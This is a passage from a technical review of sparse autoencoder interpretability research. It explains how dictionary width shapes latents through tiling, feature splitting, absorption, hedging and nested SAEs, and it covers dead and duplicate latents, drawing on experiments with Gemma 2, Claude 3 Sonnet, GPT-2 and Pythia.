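The formulas give about the same result at β = 0.05, and they show why this allocation minimises the loss. Going from 1 million to 97 million latents lowers the manifold's loss from 0.50 to 0.40. Using those 96 million latents for new features would lower the loss by only about 0.001 on the same scale, because those features are so rare. An analyst would presumably prefer the new features, but the training loss does not reflect that preference.

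### Experiments on circles and spheres

Michaud and colleagues tested whether real SAEs benefit from tiling by training ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle in two dimensions. Four latents can reconstruct the circle, one for each end of two perpendicular axes. SAEs with 8 and 24 latents did slightly better by having each latent fire on a shorter arc, and the loss levelled off only after dozens of latents.

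Much of the saving plausibly comes from a lower L1 penalty. A point halfway between two perpendicular decoder directions needs a value of 0.71 on each, or 1.41 in total, while a latent pointing straight at it needs a value of 1. Averaged around the circle, the total needed for exact reconstruction falls from 1.27 with four evenly spaced latents to 1.05 with eight, but only to 1.01 with 24.

Higher-dimensional spheres absorbed far more latents. The loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, and for hollow spheres of dimension 6 to 8 the measured β was about 0.05. The formulas above imply that features like these would use much of a wide dictionary's latents.

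However, the points on a hollow sphere all have the same magnitude. When the points also varied in magnitude, between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling once the SAE had about twice as many latents as the feature had dimensions. The SAEs had probably learned a set of axes, with one latent for each end of each axis. JumpReLU SAEs behaved the same way.

The encoder's threshold may explain this. A latent can pick out a short arc only if its threshold is high, and the width of the arc then depends on the input's magnitude. With a threshold of 0.9, a latent fires within 26° of its preferred direction at magnitude 1, within 63° at magnitude 2, and not at all at magnitude 0.5. Latents whose arcs fit together at one magnitude therefore overlap at larger magnitudes and leave gaps at smaller ones.

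Michaud and colleagues consider the best argument against runaway tiling to be that features in real networks usually vary in intensity. But they leave open which regime real SAEs are in, because nobody knows α or β for a language model.

Their estimates of α are rough. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, they ranked latents by how often they fired and measured how quickly the frequency fell with rank. The slopes were −0.74 and −0.57, which they interpreted as α between 0.5 and 0.7. But by their definition the slope should be −(1 + α), so these values would make α negative. Any positive β would then be larger than α, and tiling would not crowd out new features, at least over the ranks they measured. Absorption and tiling also distort latent frequencies, which may therefore differ from feature frequencies.

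A more speculative estimate uses the exponents at which language models improve with size, which were 0.07 and 0.34 in two well-known studies. With β = 0.05, an SAE 1,000 times wider would find about 880 times as many features under the first exponent and 220 times as many under the second, so the shortfall could be small or serious.

Other evidence is also indirect. Heavy tiling of a low-dimensional feature should leave many decoder directions nearly parallel, but Michaud and colleagues found few such pairs in Gemma Scope. However, the error exponent in Gemma 2 varies with the geometry of each layer, as expected if β determines it. Zaher and colleagues predicted most of this variation in the 9B model from a relationship fitted on the 2B model. But they attribute much of the link between geometry and the exponent to the effect of curvature on the error floor, so it is weak evidence of tiling.

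### How common a concept must be to get a latent

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) directly measured the link between a concept's frequency and SAE width. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. To look for a concept, they gave the model a short prompt naming it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent, and a human rater judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept.

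Wider SAEs covered more concepts, but even the widest, with 34 million latents, had latents for only about 60% of London boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them.

Templeton and colleagues then tested between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the SAE's training data. In all three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that are not dead). The widest SAE had only about 12 million live latents, so this frequency was slightly below one in 12 million tokens. When they rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, the curves showing a concept's chance of having a latent at each frequency roughly coincided for the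 three SAEs.

By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live latents. Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule reflects Zipf's law, under which the n-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/n. If an SAE learns concepts in order of frequency, the rarest of the n concepts it learns has a frequency proportional to 1/n.

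The allocation model predicts something close to this in both regimes. Its threshold frequency falls as n to the power −(1 + α) or −(1 + β), whichever is slower. If the smaller of α and β is about 0.2, an 11-fold increase in live latents lowers the threshold about 18-fold instead of 11-fold. That difference would be hard to detect with a few hundred concepts per SAE, so the finding supports the ordering by frequency but does not rule out tiling.

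The test also has limits as evidence about SAEs. The SAEs' training data closely resembled Claude's, so a rare concept might lack a latent because the language model represents it weakly. The name search miscounts words with several meanings, such as "lead". The test also counts a concept as found if one latent has a suitable explanation. It does not check how many other latents respond to the concept, or whether that latent's decoder direction matches the concept direction.

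### What the model predicts for one direction

The model predicts that a concept with one direction, such as "animal", has no latent of its own below the threshold width and exactly one above it. That latent fires whenever the concept is present, and its decoder direction is the concept direction. One latent would then be enough to rebuild the direction, detect the concept or steer with it, and widening the autoencoder further would not change the number needed for any of these tasks.

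The threshold depends on the number of live latents, not on the expansion factor. If the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet carried over to Gemma 2, a concept that appears once in 100,000 tokens would need about 100,000 live latents. That is an expansion factor of about 43 for the 2B model and 22 for the 27B model.

The prediction that the SAE entirely misses a concept below the threshold is too pessimistic. Templeton and colleagues point out that a "large non-capital city" latent and an "in New York state" latent together identify New York City, even if the city has no latent of its own. An analyst might then need two latents to identify a concept for which the model predicts none.

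Above the threshold, the prediction of a single latent also sometimes fails. In the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, some added latents went to new concepts, such as a group of earthquake latents in the two wider SAEs that had no apparent counterpart in the narrowest. But others went to San Francisco, which had one latent in the narrowest SAE, two in the next and eleven in the widest. If San Francisco were a single direction unrelated to any other feature, ten more latents would not have lowered the loss. The most likely explanation is that the network also represents more specific features related to San Francisco, which overlap with the general one and often occur alongside it.

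## How one concept comes to be spread over several latents

The eleven San Francisco latents in the widest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet are an example of feature splitting, where one concept is divided among several latents. Even when a concept keeps its own latent, feature absorption can stop that latent from firing on some examples of the concept. Hedging occurs when an SAE is too narrow, and one latent may then cover several concepts that tend to appear together. Absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity and hedging from the reconstruction error, so changing the width to reduce one tends to increase the other.

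### Feature splitting

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic first reported splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), after training dictionaries of many widths on a one-layer language model. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues recount an example from that paper in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). A narrow dictionary had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A wider one had three: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 text that encoded ordinary characters.

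In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask follow another concept, the days of the week, across SAEs for GPT-2 small. The SAE with 768 latents (expansion factor 1) had one latent for the days of the week. The SAE with 49,152 latents (expansion factor 64) had separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on. The decoder direction of the smaller SAE's single latent was close to the average of the decoder directions of the separate latents.

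Sometimes each new latent probably does match a separate feature in the network, since GPT-2 presumably represents Monday and Friday differently. But splitting can also lower the loss when there are no finer features to find. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions, and therefore only two true features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower total loss than the best dictionary of two, at every sparsity penalty weight up to about 7.

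Makelov and colleagues also found that a feature of GPT-2 small representing the order of two names in a sentence, which has only two possible values, was spread over at least ten latents. Most of the ten fired on small, separate sets of prompts with no recognisable theme. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents play different roles in the model.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

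Absorption can occur when one feature implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". Let a and g be orthogonal unit vectors, where a is the direction for "animal" and g is the direction for whatever is specific to dogs. The activation is a + g on text about dogs and a on text about an animal that has no feature of its own.

The obvious SAE has one latent for each direction. On dog text, both latents fire at 1, so the total activation is 2 and the L1 penalty is 2λ. Now change the decoder direction of the "dog" latent to

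$$\frac{a+g}{\sqrt{2}}$$

which also has length 1. This latent reconstructs a + g exactly by firing at √2, with no help from the "animal" latent. Total activation falls from 2 to about 1.41, the number of active latents falls from two to one, and the reconstruction is still perfect.

A ReLU encoder can produce these values. The "animal" latent needs the encoder row a − g, because

$$(a-g)\cdot a = 1, \qquad (a-g)\cdot(a+g) = 0$$

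It then fires on other animals but not on dogs. The "dog" latent needs the row √2g, which gives √2 on dog text and 0 on text about other animals.

Training can also reach this solution gradually. Suppose the "dog" latent takes over a fraction δ of the animal direction on dog text, with its decoder direction rescaled to length 1. The total activation on dog text is then

$$T(\delta) = 1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

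This falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1, so every small step towards absorption lowers the loss.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the effect absorption in *A is for Absorption* and published a similar proof. Their proof does not rescale the merged direction, so the total falls to 1. Trainers usually fix the length of decoder directions, because an SAE could otherwise reduce its L1 penalty just by making them longer. With that constraint, absorption still lowers the loss, but by less.

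Chanin and colleagues confirmed the prediction with four artificial features at right angles in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one but still recovered the two unrelated features. A variant of TopK showed the same pattern in a similar test. TopK has no L1 penalty, but absorption leaves one of its k active latents free to reconstruct something else.

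Absorption affects the three counts differently. In the example, the "animal" latent's decoder direction is still exactly a, so one latent is enough to rebuild the direction or to add the concept when steering. Detecting animals takes the "animal" latent plus every latent that has absorbed part of the concept. Suppressing the concept on dog text requires changing the "dog" latent, because the "animal" latent is already zero there.

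Shi and colleagues point out that the derivation compares only one family of solutions, for two features at right angles with fixed strengths, and does not prove that the best possible SAE absorbs. Chanin and colleagues relaxed two of the assumptions in further experiments and found partial absorption. When the strength of the general feature varied, its latent fired at only 0.22 on inputs with both features at full strength, and stopped firing when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75. The general latent probably fires at all because the merged latent adds the two directions in fixed proportions, so its output sometimes has to be corrected. When the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both features.

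### The first-letter experiments

Researchers can use spelling to study perfect implications in a real language model, because the word "short" always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and then a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the residual stream at the new word, then searched the Gemma Scope SAEs with 16K and 65K latents (expansion factors of 7 and 28) for latents that tracked the same letter.

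One 16K SAE had a latent that fired on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a latent for that specific word fired instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the general latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

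To check whether the model used this component, Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time and measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Zeroing the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. When they first removed the probe direction from the "short" latent, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect, which indicates that this latent carried the first-letter information for this word.

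Absorption would produce this low cosine if the specific feature is much stronger than the general one. If it is s times as strong, the total activation is 1 + s with separate latents and √(1 + s²) with a merged latent. At s = 5, merging reduces the total from 6 to 5.1, which removes nearly all of the activation that the general latent would add. The merged direction then has a cosine of only 0.2 with the general direction, so an analyst who looked only for decoder directions close to the probe would easily miss the absorbing latent.

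To compute an SAE's absorption score, Chanin and colleagues first allow for ordinary splitting. They add latents to a sparse probe for each letter as long as each addition raises the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found.) In one SAE, the letter L had separate latents for upper and lower case, and adding the second raised F1 by about 0.08.

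Next, they find words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of the chosen latents fires. For each word, they estimate how much the model's answer depends on each active latent. They count the word as absorbed if the most important latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1. The absorption rate for a letter is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words starting with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

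Absorption rates were higher in wider SAEs and in those with lower L0. According to Shi and colleagues, the mean rate reached about 0.35. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in SAEs they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including TopK SAEs. The effect of width makes sense because a wider SAE has room for more single-word latents, each of which can absorb the first letter of its word.

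The measured absorption rates are less certain than the existence of absorption. The width comparison covers only two widths, one model and one kind of concept. The score misses words on which the general latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorption, so Chanin and colleagues consider it an underestimate. But they chose its thresholds by inspection, and Shi and colleagues note that Chanin and colleagues did not estimate false positives. The method also stops working after about layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the first-letter information to a later token.

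Chanin and colleagues also tested steering by setting the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and activating the latent for another letter at its usual strength. On average, this changed the model's answer more successfully with 16K SAEs than with 65K ones, but it worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce such differences, but Chanin and colleagues did not test whether it caused them.

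### Hedging in narrow SAEs

A narrower SAE has fewer specific latents to absorb a general feature, but it may not have enough latents for every feature. According to a later paper by Chanin and others, as described by Shi and colleagues, an SAE that cannot represent two correlated features separately can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing them in one latent. This mixing, called hedging, becomes stronger as the SAE gets narrower.

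The animal example shows why. Suppose the SAE has only one latent for both a and g, and one in five animal texts is about dogs. Ignoring the sparsity penalty and the offset, the direction with the lowest squared error is the main axis of the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

which holds the average products of the two features' strengths on animal texts. This axis is tilted 13° from a towards g. If half of the animal texts were about dogs, the tilt would be 32°. The latent would then add some of the dog direction even on text about cats.

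Hedging therefore distorts the decoder direction, which absorption leaves intact in the simple example. An analyst might find one latent that detects animals well but need others to remove the dog component from its decoder direction. A very narrow SAE may not have those other latents.

L0 also affects the mixing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, cited by Shi and colleagues, found mixtures of correlated features when L0 was too low and a different kind of mixture when it was too high, and concluded that many commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. Lower L0 also increased absorption in the first-letter experiments, so some problems blamed on width may come from sparsity instead.

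An SAE latent that mixes two correlated features may describe the network correctly, because the network itself may store both features along one direction. Experiments with known input features cannot show whether a language model stores features this way.

### Moving latents between SAEs

To find out how much of a wider SAE is new, Leask and colleagues copied latents from wider SAEs into narrower ones, which they call stitching. Each copied latent adds a term to the reconstruction. The error should fall if the latent represents something the narrow SAE lacks, but rise if the narrow SAE already represents the same thing, because the reconstruction then includes it twice.

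Bussmann and Leask give counts for two GPT-2 small SAEs, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. They grouped the wider SAE's latents by their highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction in the narrower one, then copied each latent on its own.

| Highest cosine with the narrower SAE | Latents | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 879 | 281 | 598 |

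By this measure, 657 of the wider SAE's latents (43%) were new, and adding them all to the narrower SAE lowered its error by almost 10%. Random variation in training probably accounts for few of them, since 94% of latents had a match above 0.7 when Leask and colleagues compared two SAEs of the same width.

The similar latents were mostly refinements. Replacing groups of latents in the narrower SAE with their counterparts from the wider one usually reduced L0 but slightly increased the error. The refinements therefore mainly helped the wider SAE use fewer active latents.

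The boundary between new and refined latents is not sharp. Almost a third of the similar latents lowered the error, so they also added something new. Bussmann and Leask call their threshold of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary, and Leask and colleagues used 0.4 for SAEs with 16K and 32K latents on Gemma 2 2B.

Bussmann and Leask also built a dictionary from the new latents of successive SAEs, leaving out those that resembled latents already included. After they retrained its decoder, this dictionary of about 40,000 latents had a lower reconstruction error than a standard SAE with 98,304, but a much higher L0. An SAE can therefore use many latents to increase sparsity when fewer would be enough for reconstruction, so the omitted latents weren't necessarily useless.

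### Latents that combine several concepts

Some latents in the wider SAEs resembled several latents in a narrower one. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. An SAE can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which fire on each input. With nine latents, it can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one fires on each input. Three of the nine then represent "blue", but none points along the blue direction alone. Using one latent instead of two reduces the total activation from 2 to √2 if the colour and shape directions are at right angles, the same reduction as in absorption. Unlike in absorption, neither feature implies the other, so even independent features can end up in combined latents if the dictionary is wide enough.

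Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in a 49,152-latent SAE for GPT-2 small. They trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each decoder direction. It broke an "Albert Einstein" latent into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, electricity, astronomy and words starting with E.

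Given descriptions of these parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent from five options in 73% of 1,000 trials, compared with 20% by chance. The parts resembled latents in an ordinary SAE of similar width. When Leask and colleagues replaced the directions of the parts with the closest ones from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

This is reasonable evidence that wide SAEs contain latents that analysts can usefully break down, but weaker evidence that the network builds its "Einstein" representation from the same parts. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and Shi and colleagues point out that the test used only decoder weights, with no activations or interventions.

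Leask and colleagues conclude that no SAE width gives canonical units of analysis, meaning a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. Narrow SAEs miss some features, and wide ones contain latents that can be broken down into several parts. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. They studied only two language models and no very wide SAEs, so canonical units could exist in other models or at greater widths, but there is little reason to expect this given how latents combine.

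Some latents stay the same as width changes, including most of those that Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tracked in text embeddings. An analyst therefore has to check whether each concept's latent is stable.

### Optimal SAEs and trained ones

Two papers from 2026 examine whether splitting and absorption are unavoidable. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that any locally optimal dictionary must meet under an L1 penalty. Unlike the two-feature proof of absorption, these conditions don't require feature directions to be at right angles.

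For two latents with values z₁ and z₂, let θ be the angle between their decoder directions and μ₂ the average of z₂ over all inputs. The condition requires

$$-\cos\theta \in \left[\min_{z_1=0}\left(\frac{z_2}{\mu_2}-1\right),\ \max_{z_1=0}\left(\frac{z_2}{\mu_2}-1\right)\right]$$

where the minimum and maximum are over inputs on which the first latent is silent. Let the first latent represent "animal" and the second "dog". If both follow their features exactly, "dog" is silent whenever "animal" is. Both ends of the range are then −1, so cos θ must be 1, which would make the two directions identical. An optimal SAE therefore cannot have separate latents for "animal" and "dog" that both fire on every dog.

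An autoencoder can avoid the problem through splitting, where it has a latent for each kind of animal and none for animals in general. Absorption also avoids it, because the general latent becomes one for all the animals without a latent of their own. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting.

The condition is strict when one feature perfectly implies another, but lenient when the implication is nearly perfect. If "dog" fires even once while "animal" is inactive, the maximum can become large enough that orthogonal directions satisfy the condition. An SAE can also satisfy it and still show partial absorption, which Chanin and colleagues found when the specific feature appeared alone 5% of the time. Dorrell tested an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents on the kind of text it was trained on, but did find violations on French and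 German text and on code. These results fit the theory, but support it only modestly because the test is so lenient.

Dorrell also shows that splitting has no natural end point until every direction in the data has its own latent. If two latents fire on an input, a new latent pointing at that input can reconstruct it with less total activation. Inputs close to the offset are an exception, because the saving would be smaller than the penalty. The proof assumes ideal latent values for every input, not the values a one-layer encoder can compute, so it describes the pressure on a wide SAE to split latents better than it describes the latents the SAE actually learns.

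Trained SAEs may not reach these optimal solutions. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, created artificial activations from 256 known directions in 64 dimensions. The directions formed 128 pairs, and in a chosen fraction of the pairs, one feature appeared only when the other did. Plascencia trained 200 ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, varying the penalty, the fraction of such pairs and, in one setting, the width.

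The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none achieved full recovery, which required a separate latent with a cosine of at least 0.95 for each of the 256 directions. In a typical run, half of the true directions had no latent with a cosine above 0.5 to 0.7. No SAE had a latent that met the definition of a merged pair, even when every feature belonged to such a pair. Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained on small random batches as is usual in practice, also produced no full recoveries or merged pairs.

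Width had the largest effect of any setting. Doubling it from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of recovered directions from 0.1% to 3.6%, and the median best cosine from 0.57 to 0.71. The doubling also produced the only splits, in 5 of 20 runs. These SAEs had more latents than there were true features, so the extra capacity both improved recovery and allowed duplicates.

The experiment is another reason not to judge latents by reconstruction error, but it provides little evidence about absorption in SAEs like those in Gemma Scope. On each input, the SAEs with 256 latents had about 75 to 123 active, although the data had only 64 dimensions and four to eight active features. Absorption reduces activation by replacing two latents with one, which may hardly matter when so many are active. The definition of merging was also strict, since it excluded any latent with more than a small component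 outside the two features' directions.

### Nested SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to reduce splitting and absorption. The trainer puts the latents in a fixed order and chooses several cut-off points, such as the first 2,000, the first 8,000 and all 32,000. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors at every cut-off, so the first 2,000 latents must reconstruct the activation without the rest. This favors early latents that represent general features and keep firing when a more specific latent is available.

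The dog example shows how this discourages absorption. The "animal" latent is in the first group, and the "dog" latent is added in the second. On dog text without absorption, the first group reconstructs a but misses g, for a squared error of 1. With absorption, the "animal" latent does not fire, so the first group misses both and the squared error is 2. Absorption adds 1 to the error and reduces the penalty by only 0.59λ, so it raises the loss unless λ is above about 1.7.

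Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) introduced the method for SAEs in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Plascencia summarises their results on artificial data with a tree of known features, where standard SAEs absorbed general features and nested ones did so less. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues also report less absorption on Gemma 2 2B, but slightly worse reconstruction. The higher error is expected because the early latents can no longer specialise purely to help the full dictionary.

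Hedging is a likely second drawback. The first group is effectively a narrow SAE, so its loss can fall if the "animal" latent tilts towards common kinds of animal. In the earlier example, the tilt was 13° for a latent trained alone. The loss for the full dictionary would partly limit this tilt, because the tilted latent adds a dog component to text about other animals and the "dog" latent cannot subtract it. The best balance depends on the cut-off points and how heavily the loss weights each group.

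Small measured differences between nested and standard SAEs also call for caution because, as Shi and colleagues note, SAEBench, a benchmark suite that includes a measure of absorption, evaluated each SAE only once. They add that nesting builds a hierarchy into the SAE, so finding general latents in the first group and specific ones in later groups does not show that the network organises its concepts that way.

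## Unused, duplicate and unstable latents

An SAE's width counts every latent, including those that contribute little or nothing. Some latents are dead, meaning they never fire. Some point in almost the same direction as another latent, and others don't reappear after retraining with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. These problems usually grow with width, but L0 and the SAE's design often matter as much. They complicate any count of the latents for a concept such as "animal". Dead latents make the dictionary effectively smaller than its stated width, duplicates can inflate the count, and if a latent is unstable, the count may hold for only one training run.

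### Measuring redundancy

Choi and colleagues measured all three problems in SAEs for two vision models (CLIP and DINOv2) and two language models (GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M), all with 768-dimensional activations. They call a latent dead if it fires on fewer than one input in a million. They tested the language SAEs on 20 million tokens, so a latent had to fire at least 20 times to count as alive. A latent that responded perfectly to a concept found once in five million tokens would therefore count as dead.

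To count duplicates, they exclude dead latents and group the rest so that every pair within a group has a cosine similarity above a threshold. Every latent in a group of two or more counts as a duplicate. They average the counts from thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. An isolated pair with a cosine similarity of 0.75 counts as two duplicates at each of the first two thresholds and none at the others, so it adds 1 to the average.

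This measure uses only decoder directions, so two latents can count as duplicates even if they fire on different inputs, as latents produced by feature splitting often do. For example, if the decoder directions of a "dog" latent and a "cat" latent each contain the animal direction at twice the strength of their own specific part, their cosine similarity is 0.8.

Choi and colleagues compare SAEs trained with two different seeds by pairing each latent in one with exactly one in the other and averaging the pairs' cosines. They scored the recovery of known directions the same way, and random directions would again score about 0.14.

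They also correlate the activations of paired latents across inputs, to check whether the two respond to the same things. Latents with a moderate cosine similarity can still behave alike. In one Pythia-160M dictionary, a latent for the ends of sentences had a cosine similarity of 0.65 with its partner from another seed, and both fired most strongly in the same kind of context.

### Why latents die

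A latent learns only from inputs on which it fires. On any other input, ReLU or TopK sets it to zero, so a small change to its weights doesn't affect the reconstruction error. A latent that no longer fires on any input therefore gets no signal that could make it fire again. Early in training, a latent can stop firing when a large update moves its encoder row away from the data or when the sparsity penalty pushes its pre-activations below zero.

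In 2023, Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead latents by resampling them. At set points in training, they gave each one new weights aimed at inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly. Templeton and colleagues trained much larger SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. About 2% of latents were dead in the SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that up to 90% of latents could die without countermeasures. With two countermeasures, only 7% died in their SAE with 16 million latents. One was to start with the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder. The other was an auxiliary loss, known as AuxK:

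$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2, \qquad e = h - \hat{h}$$

Here e is the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and ê is an approximation of e that uses only the dead latents with the largest encoder outputs. The extra term trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Choi and colleagues use the same weight of 1/32 and up to 384 dead latents at a time, which is half the activation dimension.

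With 7% of its latents dead, OpenAI's SAE had about 15.6 million live latents. Anthropic's SAE was twice as wide but had only about 12 million. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different language models and training methods, but it shows that an SAE's nominal width can be a poor predictor of how many live latents it has.

An SAE can have many dead latents while still missing many true directions, as Choi and colleagues showed with artificial data. In one setting, the data had 12,288 known directions with very unequal frequencies, the rarest appearing on roughly one input in 2,000. TopK SAEs with 12,288 latents had an average of 1,723 dead latents, even with the auxiliary loss, and their recovery score was only 0.36. When the directions were equally common, no latents died, but recovery was only 0.18. The number of dead latents is therefore a poor guide to how much of the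 true dictionary an SAE has found.

Dead latents cause an analyst the least trouble of the three problems. They use memory and compute, but they add nothing to any reconstruction and are easy to remove.

### A sweep from 1x to 32x for one concept

In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) measured how many latents an SAE uses over an unusually wide range of expansion factors. They studied text-to-image diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture that fits a prompt, and looked for directions that change how a model draws one concept, such as a monster.

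They trained their SAEs on gradients instead of activations. They generated many pictures from the same prompt and paired them. For each pair, they calculated how the 2,048-number vector for the word "monster" would have to change to move the model's output from one picture towards the other. An SAE then broke these changes down into recurring directions. For the sweep, they trained TopK SAEs on 50,000 gradients with k = 32 and counted the latents that were among the top 32 for at least one gradient.

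| Expansion factor | Width | Latents in use | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 2,048 | 1,497 | 73% |
| 2x | 4,096 | 2,228 | 54% |
| 4x | 8,192 | 3,151 | 38% |
| 8x | 16,384 | 4,488 | 27% |
| 16x | 32,768 | 6,523 | 20% |
| 32x | 65,536 | 9,228 | 14% |

Each doubling of the width increased the number of latents in use by 41% to 49%, so the number grew roughly as the square root of the width. Skierś and colleagues conclude that most added capacity goes unused, and they choose 1x as the most efficient size. The share of latents in use supports that choice, but the number in use had not levelled off. The last doubling increased it by 2,705, which is more than the total number of latents in the 1x dictionary.

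It is hard to tell how many of these latents represent distinct ways of drawing a monster, because a latent selected once in 50,000 gradients counts the same as one selected on half of them, and some may be duplicates. Skierś and colleagues also describe a loss with no auxiliary term for dead latents, so a different training method might have kept more latents alive in the wide dictionaries. Their evidence comes from a single concept, and they report no repeated runs of the sweep.

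A 1x dictionary is also less narrow here than its nominal ratio suggests. Skierś and colleagues ran principal component analysis on the gradients for five concepts and kept the components that explained at least 2.5 times the average share of variance. That left 65 to 95 components per concept, while the 1x SAEs used between 1,425 and 1,880 latents, or around 20 for each component kept.

Other work suggests that the strength of the sparsity penalty affects whether the feature count levels off as the dictionary widens. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks trained on sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether a small, fixed subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. The task has a limited number of such subsets to learn, so the feature count should stop growing once the dictionary is wide enough. It did level off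 when the penalty was adequate, but kept growing with the dictionary when the penalty was weak.

The monster SAEs may have been under weak pressure in this sense. Thirty-two active latents is a lot for data with so few strong components, so the SAEs could spread the same variation over more and more directions. Repeating the sweep with a smaller k would test this explanation. The two counts also differ because Bereska and colleagues weight latents by their share of the total activity, so rarely used latents add little to their count.

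### Separating width from L0

Choi and colleagues trained SAEs with 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 latents (4x, 8x and 16x expansion). They trained each width at L0 values of about 32, 64 and 128, with three seeds per setting, so the effect of width can be seen at a fixed L0.

| SAE | Measure | L0 | 4x | 8x | 16x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, ReLU | Dead latents | 32 | 6 | 845 | 7,243 |
| GPT-2 small, ReLU | Dead latents | 128 | 0 | 0 | 119 |
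| Pythia-160M, ReLU | Duplicates | 32 | 247 | 640 | 1,369 |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | Duplicates | 128 | 45 | 172 | 490 |
| Pythia-160M, TopK | Duplicates | 32 | 15 | 51 | 121 |
| Pythia-160M, TopK | Duplicates | 128 | 1 | 4 | 19 |
| Pythia-160M, TopK | Agreement between seeds | 32 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Pythia-160M, TopK | Agreement between seeds | 128 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| CLIP, TopK | Agreement between seeds | 32 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
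| CLIP, TopK | Agreement between seeds | 128 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On GPT-2 small, the widest ReLU SAEs had an expansion factor of 16, but at an L0 of 32 only about 5,000 of their latents were live, which gives an effective expansion factor of 6.6. At an L0 of 128, almost all of the latents were live. Raising L0 in proportion to width, from 32 at 4x to 128 at 16x, would have hidden the problem almost completely, with 6, 0 and 119 dead latents at the three widths.

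The TopK SAEs for GPT-2 small had no dead latents at any width or L0. They were trained with the auxiliary loss and the ReLU SAEs were not, so the loss may explain the difference in dead latents more than the activation function does. The loss does not always prevent dead latents, however. On DINOv2, the 16x TopK SAEs with an L0 of 32 had 1,300 dead latents on average, and the number varied widely between seeds.

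The number of duplicate latents grew somewhat faster than dictionary width. On Pythia-160M at an L0 of 32, duplicates rose from 8% to 11% of the ReLU dictionary, but only from 0.5% to 1% of the TopK dictionary. One likely reason for the difference is that an L1 penalty gives no incentive to merge identical latents. If the activations of two identical latents sum to 2, the penalty is the same however that total is split. Under TopK, a second copy that fires on the same input takes up one of the k places and adds nothing to the reconstruction.

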